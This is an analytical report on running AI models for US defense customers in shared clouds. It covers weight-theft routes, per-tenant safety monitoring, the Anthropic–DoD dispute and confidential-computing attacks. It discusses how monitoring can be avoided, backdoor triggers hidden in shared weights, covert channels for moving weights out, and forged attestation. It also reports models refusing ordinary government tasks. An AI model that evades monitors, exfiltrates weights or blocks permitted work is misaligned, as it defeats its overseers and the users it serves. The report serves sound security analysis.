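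By RAND's count, leading models had leaked once or twice before 2025. The cases involved models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaked from copies that the developers had given to people outside the company, which is also how a model reaches a government customer's machines.

### How defense use changes the risk

A developer that serves the public, unclassified military users and users on a Secret network needs at least one copy of its model for each group, and may need more if customers run the model in their own facilities. RAND treats less secure extra copies as a separate route to theft, because an attacker can bypass a well-defended cluster and attack the weakest site. If ten sites each had an independent 1 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be nearly 10 percent.

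Some of the extra sites will be safer than the original. A Secret cloud has no connection to the internet, so an intruder cannot send the weights out over an ordinary network link. But 140 gigabytes fits on a thumb drive, and someone has to carry software updates in. The risk therefore shifts toward staff and the handling of storage devices. Security clearances help, though people who held them have still leaked classified documents. For SL5, RAND recommends transfer rules that would stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

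The weights of a model tuned on classified data might reveal some of that data. Under US rules, material that incorporates classified information generally takes on its classification. It is less clear whether weights incorporate a given document, since a model may memorize one passage and retain only a vague trace of another. A cautious office would classify the tuned weights at the same level as the training data. The developer's uncleared engineers could then no longer inspect the model, and the developer could not use the tuned weights in its public product.

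The secret part of a model may also be small, because developers often save the results of fine-tuning as an add-on file that changes the behavior of a much larger model. A 200-megabyte add-on would pass through a limit of 1 megabit per second in less than half an hour. Even the covert channel on the GH200 could carry it in about two days, if an attacker had planted one program alongside the add-on and another in a neighboring partition. A full model's size makes it hard to steal through a slow connection, but an add-on tuned on classified data has little of that protection and may be more sensitive than everything else in the system.

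Defense deployments can also split custody of the weights among the laboratory that owns the model, the cloud provider that runs the machines, and the government that controls the classified network. The laboratory wants to protect its weights from the provider and perhaps from the government, while the government doesn't want the laboratory to read its prompts. Whoever holds the decryption keys has the most power over the weights, but the provider may be best placed to notice a theft because it sees the network traffic.

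The contract therefore needs to specify who may copy the weights, who monitors outgoing traffic and who must warn the owner of a suspected theft. Otherwise the weights can be stolen before the owner is warned. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, first heard about an incident on November 2, 2026, and Greig reports that Fireworks told it on November 6 that intruders might have accessed customer data. The November 6 notice came 13 days after the second intrusion, about the time needed to transfer a 140-gigabyte model out of a cluster that limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second.

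## Whether safety monitoring can differ by tenant

Providers can set most parts of safety monitoring separately for each tenant. A defense customer can lawfully avoid much of a developer's monitoring through its contract, while a thief can escape it by copying the model's weights. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied models to the DoD on terms that differed widely over who controls the safeguards.

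Safety monitoring is separate from infrastructure security. An infrastructure security team looks for intruders, such as someone using a stolen password or a program breaking out of its container, and seldom needs to read a tenant's prompts. Safety monitoring checks whether authorized users are using the model for purposes the provider forbids and whether the model itself is misbehaving, which usually means examining the text. A provider that can't see a defense tenant's prompts can therefore still protect it from hackers, but it can't judge how the tenant uses the model.

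Safety monitoring and security monitoring overlap when someone steals an account. The intruder looks like an authorized user to the security team, but may ask the model for things the real user never would. A tenant without safety monitoring loses that chance to notice the theft.

### Which parts a provider can set for each tenant

| Part | What it does | Can it differ between tenants? |
|---|---|---|
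| Training | Makes the model itself refuse some requests | Yes, but the tenant needs its own version of the model |
| Filters | Check requests and replies, and may block them | Yes, by changing a setting |
| Stored logs | Keep requests, replies or risk scores for later checks | Yes, including where and for how long |
| Human review | Lets staff read exchanges that the filters flagged | Yes, but reviewers may need security clearances |
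| Account action | Warns, limits or suspends a user | Yes, if the provider can tell users apart |

Training is the hardest part to vary by tenant because everyone who uses the same weights gets the same trained behavior. The federal appeals court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) describes how Anthropic stops its Claude models from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons and trains them to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. Customers can't turn this off in their settings. Anthropic instead built Claude Gov, a separate group of models for national security users, which the DoD began using in March 2025.

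Safeguards meant for the public can also restrict a government office that uses the civilian version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using Anthropic's commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The court found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

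Providers also have usage policies, in which customers promise not to use a model for certain purposes. A usage policy is easy to vary because it is only a contract. Filters and logs help the provider find out whether a customer is keeping the promise, and without them it has to rely on what the customer says.

### One request in three settings

A civil defense planner has a good reason to ask a model how long a nerve agent would remain dangerous in a ventilated building, but a filter might flag the question.

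On a public service, the provider handles the request from start to finish. A filter scores the question, the model may refuse it, and another filter may check the reply. The provider can store the exchange, have an employee read it and suspend the account. It can also compare the question with the user's earlier ones, which may show whether the user is a planner or intends to poison someone.

In a government cloud region, the provider can run the same filters it uses elsewhere, but the text has to stay inside the approved boundary. The provider's usual reviewers may lack the background checks needed to read it. If requests come through a portal that appears to the provider as a single customer, the provider can't suspend one person without the portal operator's help. The provider may also have agreed to different filter settings, since a question about nerve agents, for example, is more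 often routine for an agency than for the public.

In a classified enclave with no outside connection, the provider sees nothing unless its cleared staff work inside or the government shares information with it. Anthropic, for example, could see little of the DoD's use of Claude Gov. The model's monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but the California court found that Anthropic could not read the scores and that the software could not block anything. Anthropic also could not see the DoD's prompts. These facts come largely from Anthropic's declarations, but the government did not dispute them.

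OpenAI describes a different arrangement for its classified work, in which it runs and updates the filters itself and cleared employees take part. The table below includes both arrangements.

| Setting | What the model's provider can see | What it can keep | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Requests, replies and account history | Whatever its terms allow | Single requests or whole accounts |
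| Government cloud region | Whatever the contract allows approved staff to see | Logs inside the boundary, subject to the contract | Single requests; users only if it can identify them |
| Classified use, Claude Gov | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Nothing from the DoD's prompts | Nothing, apart from what the model's training makes it refuse |
| Classified use, OpenAI's description | Enough to check its limits on use, through its own systems and cleared staff | Not public | Requests that its safeguards block |

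### What a provider may keep

Section 5.2.3 of DISA's guide for cloud providers sets out the DoD's rules on keeping and using its data. The DoD owns everything its users put into a cloud service or create there, which would include their prompts and normally the model's replies. A provider may use this data only in the ways its contract specifies. It must not "data mine" DoD email, files, databases or communications for any other purpose.

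The provider owns most of the logs that its service generates about a customer's activity, unless the contract changes this. DISA's examples are billing records, capacity data and monitoring data about malicious activity. The provider must share some or all of these with the mission owner, on terms that the contract sets.

Section 5.2.3 does not mention AI models, and a safety log can contain both the provider's data and the DoD's. A record that someone sent 40 requests on Tuesday belongs to the provider, while the text of those requests belongs to the DoD. It is less clear who owns a risk score, because the provider's software creates it from the DoD's text. Reading prompts for signs of misuse could count as prohibited data mining if the contract doesn't allow it, so a laboratory that wants to monitor a defense tenant should get written permission.

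The guide covers data only up to Secret. The DoD also puts commercial AI on networks it labels Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Limits on what a provider may do with the data on those networks have to come from other policies or the contract.

Commercial customers can also reduce monitoring. In 2025 OpenAI by default kept text sent through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but approved customers could have zero data retention. Microsoft let approved customers of its OpenAI service turn off storage and human review of their text. Like a military office, a bank or hospital may want this because text the provider never stores cannot leak from its logs.

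A provider that retains none of a tenant's text can still monitor requests with a live filter, which needs the text only while it processes each request and can block dangerous ones. But the provider can't look for patterns across several weeks, and has no text to examine if someone reports abuse. A civilian tenant with zero retention may therefore receive less scrutiny later than a defense tenant whose logs stay inside a government region.

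### The dispute between Anthropic and the DoD

Anthropic says it has supported the military on classified networks since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to do so. Its usage policy for the DoD was looser than the commercial one. The California court found that the DoD policy allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

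At first, the DoD did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The conflict began that fall, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil and the DoD asked for the right to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

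On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every DoD contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. The department's policy, as quoted by Notebookcheck, calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26, writing that it could not "in good conscience accede to their request".

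The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the DoD. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds run Claude for civilian customers. A dispute over the safeguards for a defense tenant could therefore have cut off civilian tenants too.

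The formal letter was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of DoD contracts. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei had an interest in a narrow reading, but the California court later agreed that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban.

Much of the legal argument concerned how much control Anthropic had over a model the DoD was already using. In a memorandum supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The California court found no evidence for this. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the DoD and the cloud provider test before use. By the time of the ruling,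 the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

On August 27, 2026, the court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the designation violated a procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". The court agreed that the DoD could choose another supplier.

A month later the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation under a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic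 does it". They also responded to the argument that deployed models do not change, saying that the DoD will need newer versions and that Anthropic shapes each of them through training.

The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off, but a model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. The DoD's tests should catch refusals on ordinary military tasks. They are less likely to catch a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation, just as ordinary tests missed the backdoors that researchers planted in AI agents.

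The case may not be over, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

The DoD has meanwhile replaced Claude. Michael told reporters in September that the move off Anthropic's models on classified systems was about 90 percent complete and would finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quoted him as saying that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but it doesn't explain why the DoD excluded Anthropic.

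### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on February 27, the day the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract text OpenAI published allows "all lawful purposes", and its clause on weapons applies only where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control.

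OpenAI relies on technical safeguards to enforce these limits. It writes, "We retain full discretion over our safety stack", meaning its filters and related protections. It will not supply models without safety training or install its models on devices in the field, and it will have "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It says this setup lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by running and updating classifiers, which sort requests into allowed and forbidden.

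On March 2, OpenAI and the DoD added a clause that bars the DoD from deliberately using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to OpenAI, the DoD also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use it.

These would be much stronger safeguards than Claude Gov had, but the evidence for them is OpenAI's own description. OpenAI has published contract passages that limit how the DoD may use the system, but none gives the company control over the filters. It has not published how many cleared staff take part, what they can read or how quickly they could stop a prohibited use. Its stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract.

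Google signed its agreement on April 27, the same day more than 600 of its employees protested against it. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract and would give the DoD access through an API (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The full terms are classified, and most of what outsiders know comes from the technology news outlet The Information. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites The Information's report that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose".

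Google's contract reportedly shares two concerns with OpenAI's. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quoted wording that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and requires it to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

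| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Many national security tasks, but neither of the two prohibited uses | All lawful purposes, with some stated limits | Any lawful government purpose |
| Who may change the safeguards | Anthropic, but only by training a new model | OpenAI | Google, at the government's request |
| Cleared staff | Company cleared to Top Secret level, but unable to see prompts | Engineers and safety researchers | Not public |
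| Source of the terms | Facts undisputed in court | OpenAI's account and parts of the contract | Press reports on a classified contract |

By May 2026 the DoD had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and contains no terms on filters, logs or staff.

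If OpenAI's description is right, the DoD excluded Anthropic but accepted a supplier with more technical control. OpenAI can update filters on a running system, while Anthropic could do nothing to a model after delivery. This suggests that the DoD cared more about whether a supplier accepted its contract language than about the supplier's technical ability to interfere.

### The arguments over who should control the safeguards

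The government's strongest argument is that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Michael said that in a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had expected the DoD to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its limits. Few commanders would accept having to make such a call during an attack, even if they agreed with the limits. Amodei has denied wanting any role in operational decisions.

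Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports linked the question to the January 2026 raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the DoD that the company did not object to the use. Even so, the department had some reason to worry about depending on a supplier that might object later.

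The need for secrecy also supports the government's position. A prompt can reveal a target or a weakness, and each person who reviews it might leak it. This is a good reason to limit who reads prompts, but a weaker reason to have no monitoring, because software or cleared staff can monitor prompts inside the enclave.

The laboratories argue that they know best how their models fail. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company never tested Claude for either prohibited use and doubts that it would be reliable in lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei also told the DoD that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a rule allowing every lawful use may allow too much. OpenAI adds that a usage policy alone is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's experience with Claude Gov supports that point, because the company had no way to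 detect breaches of its own policy.

Critics of the government object mainly to how it treated Anthropic. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the law was meant "to keep foreign adversaries out of our supply chains". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the law did not cover a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a narrower threat. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain.

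That uncertainty extends to safety monitoring, because if a trained refusal can count as denying a product's function, a filter that blocks a request might too. A laboratory that keeps such filters faces less legal risk if its contract expressly allows them.

Others think the laboratories ask for too much or concede too much. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, took the court's central point to be that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner wrote that his own company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Legal experts cited by The Decoder also considered Google's limits unenforceable.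 Amodei, who runs a competitor to OpenAI, called its safeguards "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked, and he apologized for the message's tone.

The DoD could have flagged prompts reviewed inside the enclave by people who answer to neither the supplier nor the operational unit. This would address much of both sides' concern. The supplier would provide the filters and explain the model's weaknesses, but no company employee could halt an operation. It would not satisfy a laboratory that thinks a lawful use is wrong. That disagreement belongs in contract negotiations or in Congress, where Axios found little progress on rules for military AI as of April 2026.

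### Security effects of different rules on a shared system

Monitoring rules that differ by tenant work only if each request goes to the right version of the model. If an application in a government cloud calls the public version of a model by mistake, the text may end up in logs that uncleared employees can read. The model may also refuse legitimate work, as happened at the CDC, though that agency was using the commercial version openly. The opposite mistake could give a civilian user a model with looser filters and no one monitoring its use.

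Even a very low error rate matters at this scale. If GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users each sent ten requests a week and one request in a million went to the wrong system, 20 would be misrouted every week, and one of them could contain a deployment date.

The risk of applying the wrong monitoring rules is greatest when tenants share a running service and only an account label selects the rules. One software fault could then apply the wrong rules to everyone, much as a fault at Microsoft let a consumer signing key open government mailboxes. Separate copies of the service with separate credentials are safer, because each copy rejects requests that carry another copy's credentials. The provider should also reject unlabeled requests rather than default to civilian or defense rules, since either would be wrong for some tenants.

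Safety logs can also become a target. Filters pick out prompts about weapons, attacks and vulnerabilities, so a store of flagged prompts from a defense tenant would save a spy from searching through all of the tenant's prompts. Risk scores alone reveal less, but a sudden rise in one unit's scores could show that it was planning something. A provider should protect these logs at least as well as the original data and keep them in the same enclave.

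Deleting logs quickly reduces this danger but also destroys evidence. The hackers in the Air Force's Cloud One may have gone unnoticed for seven months or more, and logs kept for only 30 days would not show how such an intrusion began. One compromise is to delete the text early and keep a limited record of times, accounts and scores for longer. Investigators could then see when an account's behavior changed, but could not read what its user asked.

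Separate monitoring also keeps the provider from applying lessons from one tenant to others. On a public service, the provider can use one customer's attempted misuse to improve the filters that protect everyone. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov because it had no access to the risk scores. It received feedback from the DoD's tests, but those only cover problems that someone thought to look for.

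This matters most for faults in weights that civilian and defense users share. Suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase that appears only in classified documents. Staff in the enclave might notice the model behaving strangely, but if they treat the whole incident as secret, the developer will keep supplying the faulty weights to other customers. Civilian users would be safe from that phrase, but the poisoned data that created the backdoor might have planted other triggers.

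Information can move into an enclave more easily than out of it. A provider can deliver new filters with its other software updates, although an enclave that installs updates every few months will run older filters than the public has. Before information can leave, someone with a clearance has to remove the classified details and get approval to release the rest. OpenAI's cleared researchers could do this for its own models. A contract could also require the DoD to report certain faults to the developer within a fixed time, describing the failure but not the mission.

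The DoD now uses models from several companies and may be the only party able to compare incidents across all of them. OpenAI writes that the department plans a working group of AI laboratories, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The group would also be a reasonable place to exchange reports of model failures. Without such an exchange, two suppliers could investigate the same fault in separate enclaves without either learning that the other had found it.

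## How well dedicated hardware and confidential computing protect tenants

A defense tenant can reduce many of the risks of a shared cluster by sharing less with other customers, but each step toward full separation leaves more hardware idle, costs more or takes longer to set up. With confidential computing, the tenant keeps using the provider's machines, and the hardware prevents the provider from reading what runs on them. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection, so it works best in a building the tenant already trusts.

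### Partitions, whole GPUs and whole servers

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits one GPU into partitions, is the cheapest way to separate tenants in hardware. It prevents tenants from directly reading each other's data or using up all the GPU's capacity, but information still leaks between partitions through timing.

Renting a whole GPU removes the leaks inside the chip and stops other tenants from flipping bits in its memory. But the tenant still shares the server. A program that escapes its container could take over the host, and Song and colleagues found a timing leak between separate GPUs in the same server. Renting the whole server removes both risks.

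How much dedicated hardware sits idle depends on the size of the tenant's model. An office whose model fits in one of seven MIG partitions would use about a seventh of a dedicated GPU, or one fifty-sixth of a dedicated server with eight GPUs. A tenant whose model needs all eight GPUs would leave none idle. Dedicated servers therefore waste the most hardware when they serve small offices, which are also the tenants most exposed to timing attacks.

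NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for companies that operate GPU clouds, recommends one tenant per server where possible. It calls putting several tenants' virtual machines on the same server "inherently less secure" and adds that a server's GPUs work together most efficiently for a single tenant. Operators who mix tenants need a strong barrier between them, such as a hardened hypervisor or a data processing unit, which can handle networking and security separately from the host's main processor. NVIDIA sells more GPUs when tenants share fewer of them, but the published attacks support its advice.

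A tenant can also rent "bare metal", a server without the provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA considers this the best isolation for a single server because it also greatly reduces the operator's access. It is the most expensive option because the operator has to prepare and clean the whole machine for each customer. The guide gives no prices and concludes that virtual machines suit most needs.

### Separate networks, storage and control planes

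A tenant with its own servers may still share the network that connects them. Within one large server, the provider can also divide the GPU-to-GPU connections among several tenants. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. When two tenants ran at once, each saw only its own two GPUs.

The B300 server's GPUs can be assigned in groups of one, two, four or eight, so a tenant that needs five in one group has to take eight and leave three idle. The provider's software controls where traffic between the GPUs can go, and Yin and Wang found that tenants cannot verify those routes. Assigning the whole server to one tenant avoids the problem.

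Encrypting each tenant's stored data under its own keys is usually cheaper than buying separate disks. But only a separate storage system and network would hide how much data a tenant moves or keep other tenants' heavy use from slowing its access.

Giving each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane, as NVIDIA recommends, limits how far a break-in can spread. The operator may run several of these control planes on the same physical servers, in separate virtual machines. This separation keeps a misbehaving tenant from disrupting the others, but someone who takes over the provider's own control plane could still reach every tenant.

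A separate control plane can also be badly run. The Air Force's Cloud One had its own management layer for military customers, and hackers still got in. Each additional control plane needs staff to install security fixes and read its logs, and a neglected one could be easier to attack than a shared one.

### Air-gapped sites

Google's air-gapped cloud for Secret data has no connection to outside networks and includes its own systems for identity, encryption keys, monitoring and intrusion detection. Google Cloud lists all of these systems, along with the Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash models, as covered by the service's IL6 authorization. An intruder in Google's public control plane should therefore have no network route to the Secret cloud's control plane.

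Several risks remain inside the air gap. One federal agency could still attack another on a shared server, a backdoor in a Gemini model would be installed along with it, and an employee could carry the weights out on a storage device.

Google also supplies an air-gapped appliance, which goes further because it has only one tenant. The DoD has sole custody of the hardware and the data on it, according to Google Cloud, whose guidance for the appliance covers IL5 data. This removes neighboring tenants and Google's own staff as everyday risks, but it gives the DoD much of the work that a cloud provider normally does:

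- installing updates every month, and sooner after an urgent warning;
- rotating network credentials and certificates every 90 days;
- keeping the disk encryption keys on small hardware devices and shipping them separately from the appliance;
- copying the logs to a central server and reviewing them regularly.

Google scans a reference device for vulnerabilities and supplies the fixes, but customers have to check that the fixes worked on their own units. The appliance has little room for logs, and if a unit is lost or destroyed, any logs that nobody has copied are lost too. An office without skilled administrators could be less safe with its own appliance than in a well-run shared cloud.

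Adding capacity also takes longer at an air-gapped site. A shared cloud can often provide another server within minutes, while the operator of an air-gapped site may first have to buy one, wait for delivery and inspect it.

### How confidential computing works on a GPU

Normally, whoever controls a host can read the memory of the virtual machines on it. Confidential computing prevents this by combining a security feature in the server's main processor, usually Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, with one in the GPU. NVIDIA introduced the GPU feature with its Hopper generation and now also supports it on Blackwell and Rubin, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*.

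The process works as follows:

1. The main processor starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A hardware firewall blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its controls.
3. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on encryption keys. The data they exchange then passes through the host in encrypted form.
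4. The GPU issues an attestation report, a signed list of digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The signature depends on a secret that NVIDIA put in the chip during manufacture. The main processor issues a similar report about the virtual machine.
5. A program called a verifier checks the signatures, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's reference values.
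6. If the reports pass, the tenant's key server sends the keys that decrypt the model's weights.

The tenant can run the verifier inside its own virtual machine or use NVIDIA's remote service. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests. Even a tenant that runs its own verifier depends on NVIDIA for the certificates and reference values. An air-gapped site would need to keep local copies of these and update them.

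A valid attestation report shows that the expected firmware and settings are in place but, like a signature on a model file, does not show that the software is free of flaws or that nobody poisoned the model.

Even in confidential mode, the host can learn about a tenant's activity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examined this mode on an H100 and found that the system encrypts the contents of management commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable, so the host can track when the virtual machine issues them. The time a transfer takes can also reveal its approximate size. The researchers counted 1,042 control fields that the host could read, most of them with no public documentation. They could not determine how well the closed part of NVIDIA's software protects data.

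The host can also stop the tenant's work at any time. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain that the threat model, the list of attacks the technology is designed to resist, excludes attacks on availability. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip itself.

The GPU has to compute on readable data, so the firewall may be the only protection for its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory but the Blackwell-generation B100 does. Yin and Wang write that the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, uses only a firewall, but the study they cite for this tested an H100. It is therefore unclear whether Blackwell chips encrypt their memory. Encryption would matter mainly against an attacker who could open the chip's package, which would be difficult and might destroy the chip.

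Confidential mode also rules out some ways of sharing and connecting GPUs. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) lists MIG as unsupported. A tenant therefore has to take at least one whole GPU, which also protects it from timing leaks inside the chip. The mode also doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly. Large training jobs across many servers often depend on this feature, so confidential computing is currently better suited to models that fit in one server.

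### What confidential computing costs

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. In one B300 test by Yin and Wang, the GPU kept 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The delays come from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, and from encrypting traffic between GPUs. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the workload and the software, as the table shows. The B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

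| Source | GPU | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering requests, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering requests, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Answering requests at a limited rate | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Answering requests under heavy load | 13–27% |
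| NVIDIA | B300 | Answering requests, optimized software | 1–7.5% |

Better software can recover much of the loss. In one of the heavy-load tests, Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of it by changing one scheduling setting. Loading a model with about 120 billion weights took 287 seconds with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader they had adapted to confidential mode. Loading time matters for a service that often switches models or has to recover quickly from a crash.

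All of these figures come from companies that work on confidential computing. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but many of its own results were lower. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker, or how much speed a job loses when it spans several servers.

A provider that tunes its software could reasonably plan to lose less than 10 percent of its capacity when running models. An office that installs standard software might lose a third. A small office would still waste much more than that by renting a whole server with eight GPUs.

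According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Google Cloud supports confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, though this does not mean its IL5 customers can rent them.

### The 2025 attacks on memory encryption

In 2025 researchers published several attacks that used cheap devices installed between a server's memory and its motherboard. The attacks exploited a weakness in how current server processors encrypt memory. Until the key changes, identical data in the same location produces identical encrypted data, so an observer can recognize repetitions.

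| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the equipment | Less than 50 euros | Less than $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4, the older generation | DDR5, the current generation |
| Processors | Intel and AMD | Intel and AMD |
| Access required | Brief access to the motherboard and privileged control of the host | Physical access and control of the host's operating system |
| Main result | Read protected memory and broke AMD's attestation | Extracted keys, including one that signs Intel's attestation reports |

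Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance program could carry out such an attack without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers also thought law enforcement could carry it out, or that someone could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

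*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) did more damage to attestation on current servers. The researchers took the signing key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's system classed as trusted, and could use it to produce false reports that passed as genuine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running AI programs with no protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not need to break the GPU's own defenses to do this.

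Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change this position. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix for the TEE.fail attack (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) or for the Battering RAM team's findings (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot repair the encryption in current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a partial remedy and describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic.

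The companies' position is consistent, because both had excluded such attacks before the researchers published. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider, and the provider's employees can open a server more easily than anyone else.

Attackers may not always need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper on extracting a root secret used for attestation from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors through software alone, an attack that physical security would not stop.

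### Guarded facilities and rented ones

Technicians in a commercial data center routinely replace faulty memory, and the tenant rarely knows who they are. Without confidential computing, an administrator there could copy a tenant's data remotely. Confidential computing makes this harder, because someone would probably have to open the right server as well as control its software. But an intelligence service could still recruit a technician and an administrator, or one person who does both jobs.

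At a guarded government site, cleared staff and entry controls make this kind of tampering much harder, including the physical attacks that processor companies exclude from their protections. Confidential computing is still useful there because it protects data from a hacker who takes over the host remotely or an administrator who never enters the building. The site's physical security is less effective against a memory module that someone altered before delivery, so the site also has to control where it buys its parts.

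An attacker can forge attestation reports using a key extracted from their own machine. If a defense office sends its model's decryption key to any machine that presents a valid report, an attacker who could redirect the office's connection might use a forged report to get the decryption key without going near the guarded site.

The office can prevent this by checking the machine's identity as well as the software described in the report. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying the machine's location or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure tenants that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data center, and *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organization vouch for its machines. A list of approved machines is easier to maintain for a small government site than for a public cloud that replaces thousands of servers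 a year.

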